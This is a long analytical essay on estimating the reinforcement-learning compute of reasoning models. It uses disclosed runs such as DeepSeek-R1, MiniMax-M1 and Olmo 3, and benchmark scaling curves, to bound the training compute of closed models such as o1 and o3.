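Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in 2025, repeated Erdil's estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP and put it at about 20% of V3's pretraining. The disclosed run took 3.8% as many H800-hours as pretraining, which took 2.66 million, and adding R1's own training brings the share to 5.3%. Measured in FLOP, the disclosed run's share was only 0.2–0.4%, because RL used the chips much less efficiently. Erdil was right that RL used much less compute than pretraining, but the gap was larger than the estimate implied.

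The same article suggested using R1 as a baseline for o1 because the two models had similar benchmark scores. With OpenAI's tenfold increase from o1 to o3, that baseline would put o3 at about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using R1-Zero's corrected figure of roughly 10^22 FLOP gives about 10^23 for o3. The dollar estimate falls less, from $10 million to $2 million. These corrections lower only the estimates that use R1 as a stand-in for o1, and do not show that OpenAI used less compute than people had thought.

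Correcting only the utilisation in Erdil's baseline would make the cost estimate much worse, because the utilisation error had been keeping it close to the actual cost. Keeping the FLOP figure but replacing the 23% utilisation with the 2–4% that R1-Zero achieved would give about $8–17 million, 40 to 80 times what DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero.

The correction also weakens Epoch AI's argument that o1 and o3 were probably not many orders of magnitude below the largest training runs. Part of the evidence was that R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra had each used more than 10^23 FLOP of RL compute. The corrected estimate for R1 is below that. The figure for Llama-Nemotron Ultra assumes 30% utilisation, and at 2–4% its 140,000 H100-hours would be only 1–2 × 10^22 FLOP.

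The correction also changes forecasts of when RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs. If those runs use 10^26 FLOP and the gap closes by 2.4 orders of magnitude a year, RL catches up in 11 months starting from 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20 months starting from 10^22 FLOP. A forecast of early 2026 would therefore move to the autumn of that year, if R1 was representative of the largest RL runs at the start of 2025. OpenAI may already have been using much more RL compute than R1 did.

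Some articles kept using the old figure after DeepSeek's disclosure. In November 2025, Erdil's article still gave 6 × 10^23 FLOP, specifically 6.1 × 10^23, without a correction, and so did the article that used it as a possible baseline for o1. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* still cited the $1 million figure. By then, The Decoder had written that DeepSeek "reportedly" trained R1 with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, though that number was an outsider's estimate. A better figure is 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, or roughly 10^22 FLOP for calculations that use operations instead of chip time.

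## What do open models' RL runs imply for closed ones?

When a developer publishes the details of an RL run, outsiders can use that model as an open analogue for a closed model with similar abilities. They start from the published GPU-hours and adjust for probable differences between the two models. DeepSeek-R1 is the usual analogue for OpenAI's o1, and scaling up the o1 estimate gives $3 million to $15 million for o3. Several other developers have published enough to show how much such estimates depend on the choice of analogue.

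### RL runs with published figures

Nvidia used about 140,000 H100-hours for the reasoning RL of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, according to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025). Epoch AI converted this to about 10^23 FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation. That is under 1% of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to pretrain the original base model, Llama 3.1 405B.

Nvidia's generation speed suggests that 10^23 FLOP is too high. Each round had 72 problems with 16 rollouts each, so at most 1,152 rollouts ran at once. Nvidia reports a peak speed of 32 tokens per second "per GPU per prompt", an ambiguous unit that most plausibly means 32 tokens per second for each rollout. The run used about 140,000 chip-hours on 576 chips, so it lasted about 243 hours. At peak speed throughout, it would have produced 32 billion tokens. Generating those with a 253-billion-parameter model, at 8 FLOP per parameter per token, would take 6.5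 × 10^22 FLOP. The true figure must be lower, because the same chips spent part of the run on training instead of generation.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had an RL stage of 90 updates, each using 64 problems with 8 rollouts per problem. Epoch AI took an average rollout length of about 10,000 tokens from a chart, which gives a total of 460 million tokens. For a model with 14 billion parameters, that is 4–5 × 10^19 FLOP, or less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. At 3% utilisation, the run would need about 500 H100-hours and cost $1,000.

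*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the model's RL run took three weeks on 512 H800s, or about 258,000 GPU-hours, and cost $534,700. Before that, MiniMax had continued pretraining the base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. The model has 45.9 billion active parameters, so this extra pretraining would take 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.3 million H800-hours at 25% utilisation. The RL run therefore took about 11% as much chip time as the extra pretraining, and a smaller share of all the pretraining.

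The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, keeps unusually full records of its Olmo models. After about five days of RL for Olmo 3 Think 32B, it continued the best run for 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The extension alone took 113,000 GPU-hours. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports 97,000 GPU-hours for RL and preference tuning of the 32B Think model. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives four weeks on 200 GPUs, or 134,000 GPU-hours. The differences between these figures are small by the standards of this subject.

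Morrison and colleagues also report that the trainers processed 18.7 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.4% of what the chips could have done at their rated speed in 97,000 hours. The trainers spent about three-quarters of the time waiting for rollouts. The RL stage used about 9% as much chip time as pretraining, but only about 0.5% as many FLOP.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model's post-training budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining, but it doesn't give the amount. If the percentage refers to the original pretraining, which took 2.664 million H800-hours according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the budget was more than 266,000 H800-hours. The budget also covered fine-tuning and training separate specialist models, so the share that went to the final model's own RL stage is unclear.

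The table adds R1 and Reflection's Beam for comparison. The FLOP figures for R1 and M1 assume the 2–4% utilisation that R1-Zero achieved, and Beam's assumes an average rollout of 36,000 tokens.

| Model | Report | Active parameters | RL chip time | FLOP | Cost | Chip time relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero | Jan 2025 | 37 billion | 142,000 H800-hours | 1–2 × 10^22 | $284,000 | 5.3% |
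| Phi-4-reasoning | Apr 2025 | 14 billion | About 500 H100-hours (calculated) | 4–5 × 10^19 | About $1,000 | Under 0.01% (in FLOP) |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | May 2025 | 253 billion | 140,000 H100-hours | 1–6 × 10^22 | $280,000 | About 0.5% |
| MiniMax-M1 | Jun 2025 | 45.9 billion | 258,000 H800-hours | 2–4 × 10^22 | $534,700 | Under about 11% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Dec 2025 | 32 billion | 97,000–134,000 H100-hours | About 5 × 10^21 | $190,000–$270,000 | 9–13% |
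| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 37 billion | Over 266,000 H800-hours (all post-training) | – | Over $530,000 | Over 10% |
| Beam | 2026 | 23.4 billion | Up to 7 million GB300-hours | Perhaps 5 × 10^23 | About $35 million | – |

Beam's estimated cost is based on 18 million H100-hours at $2 each, counting each GB300 as about 2.5 H100s, the value Epoch AI uses for the similar GB200.

Some reports give only part of what is needed to calculate RL compute. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes RL on up to 512 H200s for a model with 12 billion active parameters. A week on all 512 chips is about 86,000 GPU-hours, so the total depends on how long the run lasted.

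Apart from Phi-4-reasoning, the 2025 runs in the table differed by at most a factor of about three. If RL compute had grown from R1's level as fast as OpenAI's did between o1 and o3, a run in December 2025 would have taken about 80 million GPU-hours, far more than any 2025 run in the table. Beam later used about 125 times as much chip time as R1, measured in H100-hours.

The share of compute going to post-training has also risen. DeepSeek roughly doubled it between R1 and V3.2, and Cursor attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's compute to its own additional training. DeepSeek's next model, V4-Pro, was much larger, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). If its pretraining was as efficient as V3's, it took about 7.9 million H800-hours. If post-training used 10% as much compute as pretraining, as it did for V3.2, it took about 790,000 hours.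 This is a projection, not a figure from DeepSeek.

### How to scale an open run to a closed model

An estimator multiplies the open model's GPU-hours by a ratio for each way in which the closed model differs:

closed GPU-hours = open GPU-hours × size ratio × length ratio × rollout ratio ÷ (chip speed ratio × utilisation ratio)

Take a hypothetical closed model with 100 billion active parameters. Suppose its developer ran four times as many rollouts as DeepSeek did for R1, made them three times as long, and used H100s at twice the utilisation. With a chip speed ratio of 1, the calculation is:

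142,000 × (100 ÷ 37) × 3 × 4 ÷ (1 × 2) ≈ 2.3 million GPU-hours

At $2 per hour, this costs $4.6 million.

The size ratio uses active parameters. Llama-Nemotron Ultra is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, so it does nearly seven times as much arithmetic per token as R1, even though R1 has more parameters in total.

The length ratio is less simple because developers have changed how attention works. M1 needs about a quarter as many FLOP as R1 to generate 100,000 tokens. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP per token as V3.2. Anyone who uses M1 or V4-Pro as an analogue for a closed model with ordinary attention will underestimate the compute needed for long rollouts.

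Estimators usually don't know how many rollouts the closed model's RL run used, so they tend to assume it used as many as the open model's.

Developers differ in chip utilisation and also in how much their models learn from each rollout. MiniMax tested its new RL algorithm, CISPO, against an established one, DAPO, on the same 32-billion-parameter model. CISPO reached the same score on competition mathematics in half as many updates. The Olmo team reports that improvements to its algorithms and infrastructure made RL training four times as fast. If a closed developer had similar improvements before the open one did, the estimate of its compute should be lower, but outsiders rarely know whether it did.

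The next table tests this procedure on the published runs. It starts from R1's 142,000 GPU-hours, adjusts only for active parameters, and compares the result with what each developer used.

| Model | Size ratio to R1 | Predicted GPU-hours | Actual H100- or H800-hours | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 0.86 | 123,000 | 97,000–134,000 | 0.8–1.1 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1.24 | 176,000 | 258,000 | 1.5 |
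| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 6.8 | 970,000 | 140,000 | 0.14 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.38 | 54,000 | About 500 | 0.01 |
| Beam | 0.63 | 90,000 | 18 million | 200 |

The predictions for Olmo and M1 are good, but the other three are wrong by factors of 7, 100 and 200. Some of these errors are easy to explain afterwards. Nvidia and Microsoft had first fine-tuned their models on other models' reasoning, and Reflection ran a much larger programme more than a year after R1. An outsider can't see such differences as clearly for a closed model, so they can't reliably tell whether it resembles M1 or Beam.

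### Estimating o3 from R1

The estimate for o3 takes four steps:

1. Start from DeepSeek's total of 147,000 H800-hours for R1 and R1-Zero.
2. R1 and o1 had similar benchmark scores, so assume that o1's RL stage took the same amount.
3. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, which gives 1.5 million GPU-hours.
4. OpenAI's model may be larger than R1, so multiply by 1 to 5. The result is 1.5 to 7 million GPU-hours, or $3 million to $15 million at $2 per hour.

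At R1-Zero's utilisation of 2–4%, this is between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Excluding the 5,000 hours of data creation, which aren't RL, lowers the result by 3%.

The factor of 1 to 5 corresponds to 37 to 185 billion active parameters. Epoch AI thinks o1 is probably bigger than R1 because it costs much more to use, but does not say how much bigger. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much per output token for o1 as DeepSeek did for R1. If price were proportional to size, the estimate would be 40 million GPU-hours, or about $80 million. A much smaller factor is more reasonable because the price includes OpenAI's profit margin, but the upper limit of 5 is a judgement that no measurement supports.

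The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 already includes any growth in the number or length of rollouts. Multiplying by ten and then adjusting for o3's longer reasoning would count that growth twice. Only differences between R1 and o1 need a separate adjustment.

The estimate also depends on whether the estimator carries over GPU-hours or FLOP. The calculation above carries over GPU-hours, so it implicitly assumes that OpenAI's utilisation was as low as DeepSeek's. If o1 instead took as many FLOP as R1, about 1.4 × 10^22 before adjusting for size, then o3 would have taken 1.4–7 × 10^23 FLOP. At 10% utilisation, that would have required 0.4–1.9 million H100-hours and cost $0.8 million to $4 million.

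These figures cover only the final run. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and other development work took 91–93% of the chip time spent on RL, so the whole RL effort used 11 to 14 times as much chip time as the final runs. If the same ratio held for o3, OpenAI's estimated total RL cost would be $33 million to $210 million.

That ratio may be too low for a company at the frontier, which can't skip experiments by learning from others. Figures from Denain and Wu give this idea only mixed support. MiniMax spent a larger share of its research compute on final runs than OpenAI did, as expected, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

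### Do similar scores mean similar compute?

The weakest step is the assumption that o1 and R1 used similar amounts of RL compute because they scored about the same. Epoch AI also considered Llama-Nemotron Ultra's scores comparable to o1's. Using that model instead of R1 lowers the estimate for o3 by a factor of seven, to 0.2–1 million GPU-hours, or $0.4 million to $2 million. Both estimates assume that OpenAI's model has between 37 billion and 185 billion active parameters.

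The method gives an even stranger result for a later pair of models. DeepSeek reports that V3.2 performs comparably to GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months after o3. V3.2's RL stage took at least 266,000 GPU-hours. If GPT-5's took one to five times that, it would have cost $0.5 million to $2.7 million, less than the estimate for o3. DeepSeek probably needed less compute by December 2025 to reach scores that OpenAI had reached in August, though OpenAI could have cut its RL compute that sharply. DeepSeek's budget would have to be more than five times the 266,000-hour minimum for the GPT-5 estimate to match the one for o3.

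Open developers also have far fewer chips. DeepSeek and MiniMax each used 512 chips for these runs, Nvidia used 576, and the Allen Institute used 224 to extend its Olmo run. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 384,000 H100s at the end of 2024, so it could easily have done a much larger run. *Llama-Nemotron* cites resource constraints as one reason for applying reasoning RL only to its largest model. The Olmo team got better results by continuing its best run for three more weeks, which suggests that the first version had not reached the limit of what RL could do.

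Using R1 to estimate o1's training compute could give a figure that is too low or too high. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek, which was short of chips, had more reason than OpenAI to train efficiently, so the figure could be too low. But OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and might have had better methods, which would make the figure too high. *DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that open models lag on hard tasks partly because their developers invest too little compute in post-training. That supports a higher estimate for closed models, although DeepSeek had no access to its competitors' figures either.

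Developers may also be more willing to publish a cost when it is low. MiniMax put its "rental cost of just $534,700" in the summary of its report. If expensive or wasteful runs are more likely to stay secret, published figures will tend to understate the usual cost of RL.

### What if the model learned from another model?

Some published RL runs account for only the last part of a model's improvement. Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron Ultra on R1's reasoning before starting RL, and the fine-tuning alone brought it close to R1's performance. The 140,000 GPU-hours of RL produced only the improvement beyond that point. An estimator who treats them as all the compute needed to reach o1's level leaves out the RL that DeepSeek did for R1.

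The same thing can happen within one company. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 5,000 GPU-hours for V3's post-training, out of 2.788 million in total. Those 5,000 hours do not include the RL used to train DeepSeek's R1 series of models, from which DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to V3.

RL compute is even harder to count for DeepSeek's later models. For V3.2, DeepSeek used large amounts of RL to train specialists in six areas, such as mathematics and agentic coding. It then trained a single model on their outputs and put that model through its own RL stage. For V4, DeepSeek trained specialists in a similar way but merged them through on-policy distillation, in which the combined model generates answers and learns to match the specialists' predictions on those answers. As in RL, the model generates large amounts of text during this stage, but it learns from the specialists rather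 than from a score.

Someone estimating RL compute can include the specialists' RL or leave it out, but has to make the same choice for the closed model. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic trains specialists in this way.

R1-Zero avoids most of these problems because it had no fine-tuning on worked solutions before RL. RL raised its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its training run is therefore a good measure of how much compute DeepSeek used to improve mathematical performance through RL alone. It is less useful for estimating the RL compute of a general product like o1, which may have needed RL on many other kinds of task.

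### How much does the open models' lag matter?

The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the average lag since January 2026 at about four months on Epoch's capabilities index, slightly more than in October 2025. The score gap was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed by three to six months in reasoning.

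The lag causes an error when someone matches models by date, for example by using an open model from June as an analogue for a closed model from the same month. The size of the error depends on how fast closed developers are increasing their RL compute:

| Growth in closed developers' RL compute | 3-month lag | 4-month lag | 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 1.4 times too low | 1.6 times too low | 2 times too low |
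| Tenfold every four months | 6 times too low | 10 times too low | 32 times too low |

These factors assume that an open model uses as much RL compute as the closed model it has caught up with. If open models can catch up with less, the error is larger. The comparison with GPT-5 suggests that DeepSeek may have needed much less for V3.2.

Matching open and closed models by score removes the delay between their releases from the calculation, so the o3 estimate needs no correction for it. R1 came out less than seven weeks after o1 and four months after o1-preview. But matching by score makes followers' efficiency more important, because methods improve while they catch up. The longer the delay, the less we can infer from an open model's compute about how much the first company needed to reach the same score.

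### A best guess without a bound

The amount of compute DeepSeek used to train R1 does not limit how much OpenAI could have used for o1. DeepSeek succeeded with 142,000 GPU-hours of RL, but OpenAI may still have used a hundred times as much, either to get slightly better results or because its methods were less efficient. An upper bound requires some constraint on OpenAI itself, such as the number of chips it had.

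R1's RL compute doesn't give a lower bound on o1's either. DeepSeek showed that this much RL was enough to reach o1's scores with its own base model and methods, but OpenAI might have managed with less. The minimum compute needed to reach those scores is therefore at most what R1 used, but OpenAI could have used more or less than that.

The range of $3 million to $15 million is also too narrow for a best guess, because it reflects only uncertainty about the size of OpenAI's model. A wider range could allow for o1's RL stage having been ten times larger or smaller than R1's, after adjusting for size. That is not excessive, since three of the five predictions from R1 were wrong by a factor of seven or more. The range could also allow a factor of 2.2 either way for model size and 1.4 for the step from o1 to o3. If these errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 12. The original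 range has a logarithmic midpoint of $6.6 million, so the wider range runs from about $0.6 million to $77 million.

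## Can benchmark scores reveal how much RL a model had?

Scores usually rise as a developer does more RL, so an outsider can sometimes estimate a closed model's RL compute from its score. The estimate requires a curve of score against compute, fitted to runs whose compute is known. It can work for models that share a base model, a training method and a test. It fails between developers, because the curves differ and because a model can also get a high score by being trained to imitate another model.

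Epoch AI used a version of this idea in 2025 to estimate how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted a curve of score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models and found where o1's score fell on it. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. This figure measures how much pretraining would have produced the same gain as reasoning training, not how much compute reasoning training used. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had most likely added less than 20% to the model's training compute. Treating the ninefold figure as compute used would put the addition at eight times GPT-4o's pretraining, at least 40 times Epoch AI's estimate. To estimate RL compute from a benchmark score, an outsider needs a curve of score against RL compute.

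### The ScaleRL curve

Khatri and colleagues published such a curve in October 2025, based on runs on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They held back 1,000 mathematics problems from the training set. After every 100 updates, the model attempted each of these problems 16 times, and the researchers recorded its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeeded. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the pass rate follows an S shape:

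R = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

- R is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, which the study measures in GPU-hours.
- R0 is the pass rate before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited RL compute.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the pass rate rises around that midpoint.

The researchers combined the settings that worked best into a recipe they call ScaleRL and used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the first 1,500 because early training is erratic. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645, and pass rates in the second half of the run stayed close to its predictions. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours stayed accurate up to 45,000 hours.

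The estimated ceiling depended on the choice of curve. When the first 1,500 hours of the 8-billion-parameter run were left out, the S-shaped curve gave a ceiling of 0.645. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, gave 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solved every problem on every attempt. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74 but did not change the S-shaped curve's.

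### Reading the curve backwards

Rearranging the formula gives the compute for a known pass rate:

C = Cmid × ((R − R0) ÷ (A − R))^(1/B)

With illustrative values of 0.30 for R0, 0.61 for A and 1.5 for B, a pass rate of 0.55 makes the fraction 0.25 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 4.2. Raising that to the power 1/1.5 gives 2.6, so the model's RL compute was 2.6 times Cmid. The table repeats the calculation for other pass rates and for a ceiling A that is 0.02 lower or higher, the error margin that Khatri and colleagues estimated from three ScaleRL runs.

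| Pass rate | Compute if A = 0.61 | Compute if A = 0.59 | Compute if A = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.6 × Cmid | 0.7 × Cmid | 0.6 × Cmid |
| 0.55 | 2.6 × Cmid | 3.4 × Cmid | 2.1 × Cmid |
| 0.58 | 4.4 × Cmid | 9.2 × Cmid | 3.2 × Cmid |
| 0.60 | 9.7 × Cmid | Impossible | 4.6 × Cmid |

Near the ceiling, a small difference in score means a large difference in compute. Raising the score from 0.40 to 0.55 takes about four times as much compute, and so does raising it from 0.55 to 0.60. Errors in the estimated ceiling also matter most at high scores. They hardly change the compute estimate at 0.40, but they change it by a factor of three at 0.58, and a score of 0.60 is already above the lowest of the three ceilings.

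All these results are multiples of Cmid. Someone who doesn't know Cmid in GPU-hours or FLOP can compare two models on the same curve but can't say how much compute either of them had.

### Different recipes, different curves

The method also assumes that the outsider has the right curve, and Khatri and colleagues found that the curve depends on how the developer does RL. One of the largest effects came from a mismatch between the generators and trainers, which run different software and so calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Doing the last step of that calculation in 32-bit arithmetic reduces the mismatch, and in one comparison it raised the ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. With the lower ceiling, no amount of RL would produce a pass rate of 0.55. The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the ScaleRL recipe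 was in place, so an outsider would need to know the whole recipe.

Longer rollouts had a similar effect. When the researchers raised the limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the ceiling rose from 0.61 to 0.645, but Cmid rose from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. If both runs started from a pass rate of 0.30, reaching 0.58 would take about 8,100 GPU-hours with the shorter limit and 24,000 with the longer one, a threefold difference for the same base model and test problems.

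A better base model needs less RL to reach the same score. Llama 4 Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of pretraining more systematically. They used chess because it let them train many small models. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then applied RL on chess puzzles.

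At the same RL compute, models with more pretraining solved more puzzles, and their scores also rose faster as RL continued. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. A high score can therefore come from a lot of RL on a weak base model or a little RL on a strong one. These models are tiny by commercial standards, so the exact relationship may not carry over to frontier models, but more pretraining probably helps there too.

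### A curve or a straight line?

For their own runs, Shen and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line, in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. They argue that the S-curve's ceiling can't be identified reliably unless a run is long enough for the score to level off. Most of their runs were too short for that.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two forms. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and code. They fitted both forms to the first 200 updates, where the curve and the line were often almost indistinguishable, and then continued training to 350 updates, which nearly doubled the compute. After the first 200 updates, the mathematics run stayed closer to the line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve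 predicted.

The choice between the two fits matters most when estimating compute from a score beyond the fitted range. The table uses both fits for the mathematics run's scores on the 2024 AIME competition. The model had scored 33% when the fitting period ended.

| AIME 2024 score | GPU-hours from the S-shaped curve | GPU-hours from the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,700 | 1,900 |
| 35% | 8,800 | 4,700 |
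| 37% | Impossible | 6,600 |

The choice of benchmark matters even more. In the S-shaped fits, the mathematics run reached the midpoint of its possible gain on AIME 2024 after about 800 GPU-hours, but would need about 4,200 to do so on MATH500, an easier set of problems. For LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the fitted midpoint was more than a million GPU-hours, which means the data could not determine it. ScaleRL avoids some of this difficulty because its test problems come from the same collection as its training problems. Outsiders rarely know what a closed model trained on, so they have to use public benchmarks.

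### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

There is a little direct evidence for OpenAI's models. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, one against training compute and one against the compute used for thinking at test time. OpenAI removed the numbers from both compute axes, but each covers roughly a factor of 100. In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord used the charts to compare these two ways of improving a model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises Ord's argument and replies to it.

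Ord read the charts as follows:

| Change | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times more RL compute | About 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| 100 times more thinking at test time | About 20% to 80% | 30 |

Ord treated the RL slope as half the other slope, so raising a score from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times more compute. The rounded scores in the table imply a factor of about 4,300. Ord also found the slope broadly consistent with OpenAI's training curve for o3 and with its comparisons of o1 with o3 and of o3 with GPT-5. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker support than the others because OpenAI has not said how much more RL compute GPT-5 had than o3.

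Ord was interested in what further RL would buy, but the slope can also be used in reverse:

ratio of RL compute = 10^(difference in score ÷ 16.5)

A model that scores 10 points higher than its predecessor would have had about four times as much RL compute.

Epoch AI thinks the returns to RL may be higher than Ord's slope suggests. Outsiders estimate the slope from a few points on an axis without numbers, and better algorithms can make it steeper. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, though the study used much less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs, and has probably improved its methods and tasks since.

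If OpenAI's slope has doubled, a 10-point gain implies twice as much RL compute instead of four times, and a 33-point gain implies ten times instead of 100. Cheng and colleagues' two runs show how easily the slope can change. On AIME 2024, the straight-line fit rises by about 13 points per tenfold increase in compute for the run on mathematics alone and by 22 for the run that added code. Ord's figure falls between these slopes. A 10-point gain would imply 5.9 times as much compute on the first slope and 2.9 times on the second.

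Benchmark scores also depend on how long a model thinks. On Ord's figures, doubling the tokens a model uses at test time adds about nine points, as much as 3.5 times more RL compute would. A comparison is fair only if both models think for about as long. That is difficult to arrange, because RL tends to make models think longer, and developers often report scores at the highest thinking setting.

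AIME scores are also noisy. The version used to test models has 30 questions each year, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, which on Ord's slope implies 1.6 times as much RL compute. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* that a model's average score could differ by 5 to 10 points between two sets of five attempts, which corresponds to a factor of two to four in compute. They averaged over 50 attempts to get steadier results on the 2025 exam.

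AIME scores also have little room left to rise. In the same report, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro already scores 92% on the 2024 exam. Ord's straight line would reach 100% after only three times more RL compute, so outsiders can't use the exam to measure the much larger increases that developers may have made since. A harder benchmark would have more room but would need its own curve.

### When the model learned from another model

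The method fails completely when a model has learned from another model's answers. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which learned from o3-mini, is a clear example. Microsoft fine-tuned it on answers to more than 1.4 million problems, and gave only a second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a short RL stage on mathematics. Abdin and colleagues report these scores:

| Model | RL stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
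|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | None | 74.6% | 63.1% | 67.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90 updates | 81.3% | 78.0% | 69.3% |
| o1 | Undisclosed | 74.6% | 71.4% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 142,000 H800-hours, with R1-Zero | 78.7% | 70.4% | 73.0% |

Phi-4-reasoning matched o1 on AIME 2024 without any RL stage. Phi-4-reasoning-plus beat R1 on both the 2024 and 2025 exams with less than 1% of R1's RL chip time. Its 2024 score is slightly inflated because Microsoft tested several checkpoints on that exam and released the best one. But its lead over R1 is larger on the 2025 exam, which came out after Microsoft had finalised the training data.

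An outsider who used these scores to estimate Microsoft's RL compute would be crediting Microsoft with the RL that OpenAI did for o3-mini.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of improving the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, which scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL took 17,920 GPU-hours and raised the score to 67.6%, while on-policy distillation from a stronger model took 1,800 GPU-hours and raised it to 74.4%. Someone who saw only these scores and assumed that the higher-scoring model had more RL would have been wrong.

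Scores on other benchmarks might hint at imitation. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on a stronger model's mathematical solutions, its AIME 2024 score rose from 14.3% to 63.0%, while RL on mathematics raised it to 33.1%. But the fine-tuning lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 29.4% to 18.8%, while RL raised it to 35.3%. A model that is strong at mathematics but weak at everything else might therefore have learned by imitation.

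Phi-4-reasoning doesn't fit this pattern. Microsoft included code and safety examples in the model's fine-tuning data, and the model also improved on nearly all the general tests. Its score on a test of following instructions rose from 62.3% to 83.4%. A developer that chooses its examples carefully can avoid the losses that would reveal imitation. The table shows that Phi-4-reasoning was well behind o1 in science, but o1 may have started from a larger model with more knowledge.

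### Comparing models within a series and across developers

Scores are most informative about checkpoints from one RL run, because the base model, recipe and training tasks stay the same and the developer can test every checkpoint in the same way. An outsider who has the curve for that run can use a score in its steep middle section to estimate a checkpoint's compute relative to another's, perhaps to within a factor of two. Near the ceiling, a score gives little more than a lower limit on compute. A model at 0.60 in the illustrative example had RL compute of at least several times Cmid, but could have had ten times Cmid or far more.

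Successive models from one developer are harder to compare. OpenAI reportedly built o1 and o3 on the same base model, and its o3 chart shows both on one benchmark, so outsiders can check the scores against the stated tenfold increase in compute. With each later model, OpenAI is more likely to have changed the base model, the algorithm or the mix of tasks, or to have trained on an earlier reasoning model's answers. Any of these could raise the score without more RL. Rising scores are therefore consistent with growing RL compute but give only a rough idea of how fast it grew.

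Benchmark scores don't even show which of two models from different developers had more RL. An outsider could make a rough comparison if they knew that neither model was trained on another model's outputs and that the two base models were about equally good. For closed models, nobody outside the companies knows either of these things. The previous section's estimate of o1's RL compute from R1's scores depends on both assumptions, which is a good reason to give it a wide range.

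Even within a series of models, benchmark scores give only the ratios between the models' RL compute. If OpenAI labelled a single point on the compute axis of its o3 chart, outsiders could work out the RL compute for every version of o1 and o3 shown there.

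## What range do the methods give for o3, GPT-5 and the models of 2026?

The most plausible figures for o3's RL stage run from about 0.3 million to 38 million H100-hours, or $0.6 million to $77 million. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is about ten times higher at its midpoint. For 2026, the best evidence is a disclosure from Anthropic that gives an upper limit on the total training compute of most of its recent models, but not the share used for RL.

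### o3: a loose ceiling and a fragile guess

If OpenAI had used all its chips for RL during the four months between o1 and o3, it could have used at most 1.1 billion H100-hours. That upper limit is 150 to 750 times the rough estimate of 1.5 to 7 million H100-hours obtained by scaling up from DeepSeek-R1.

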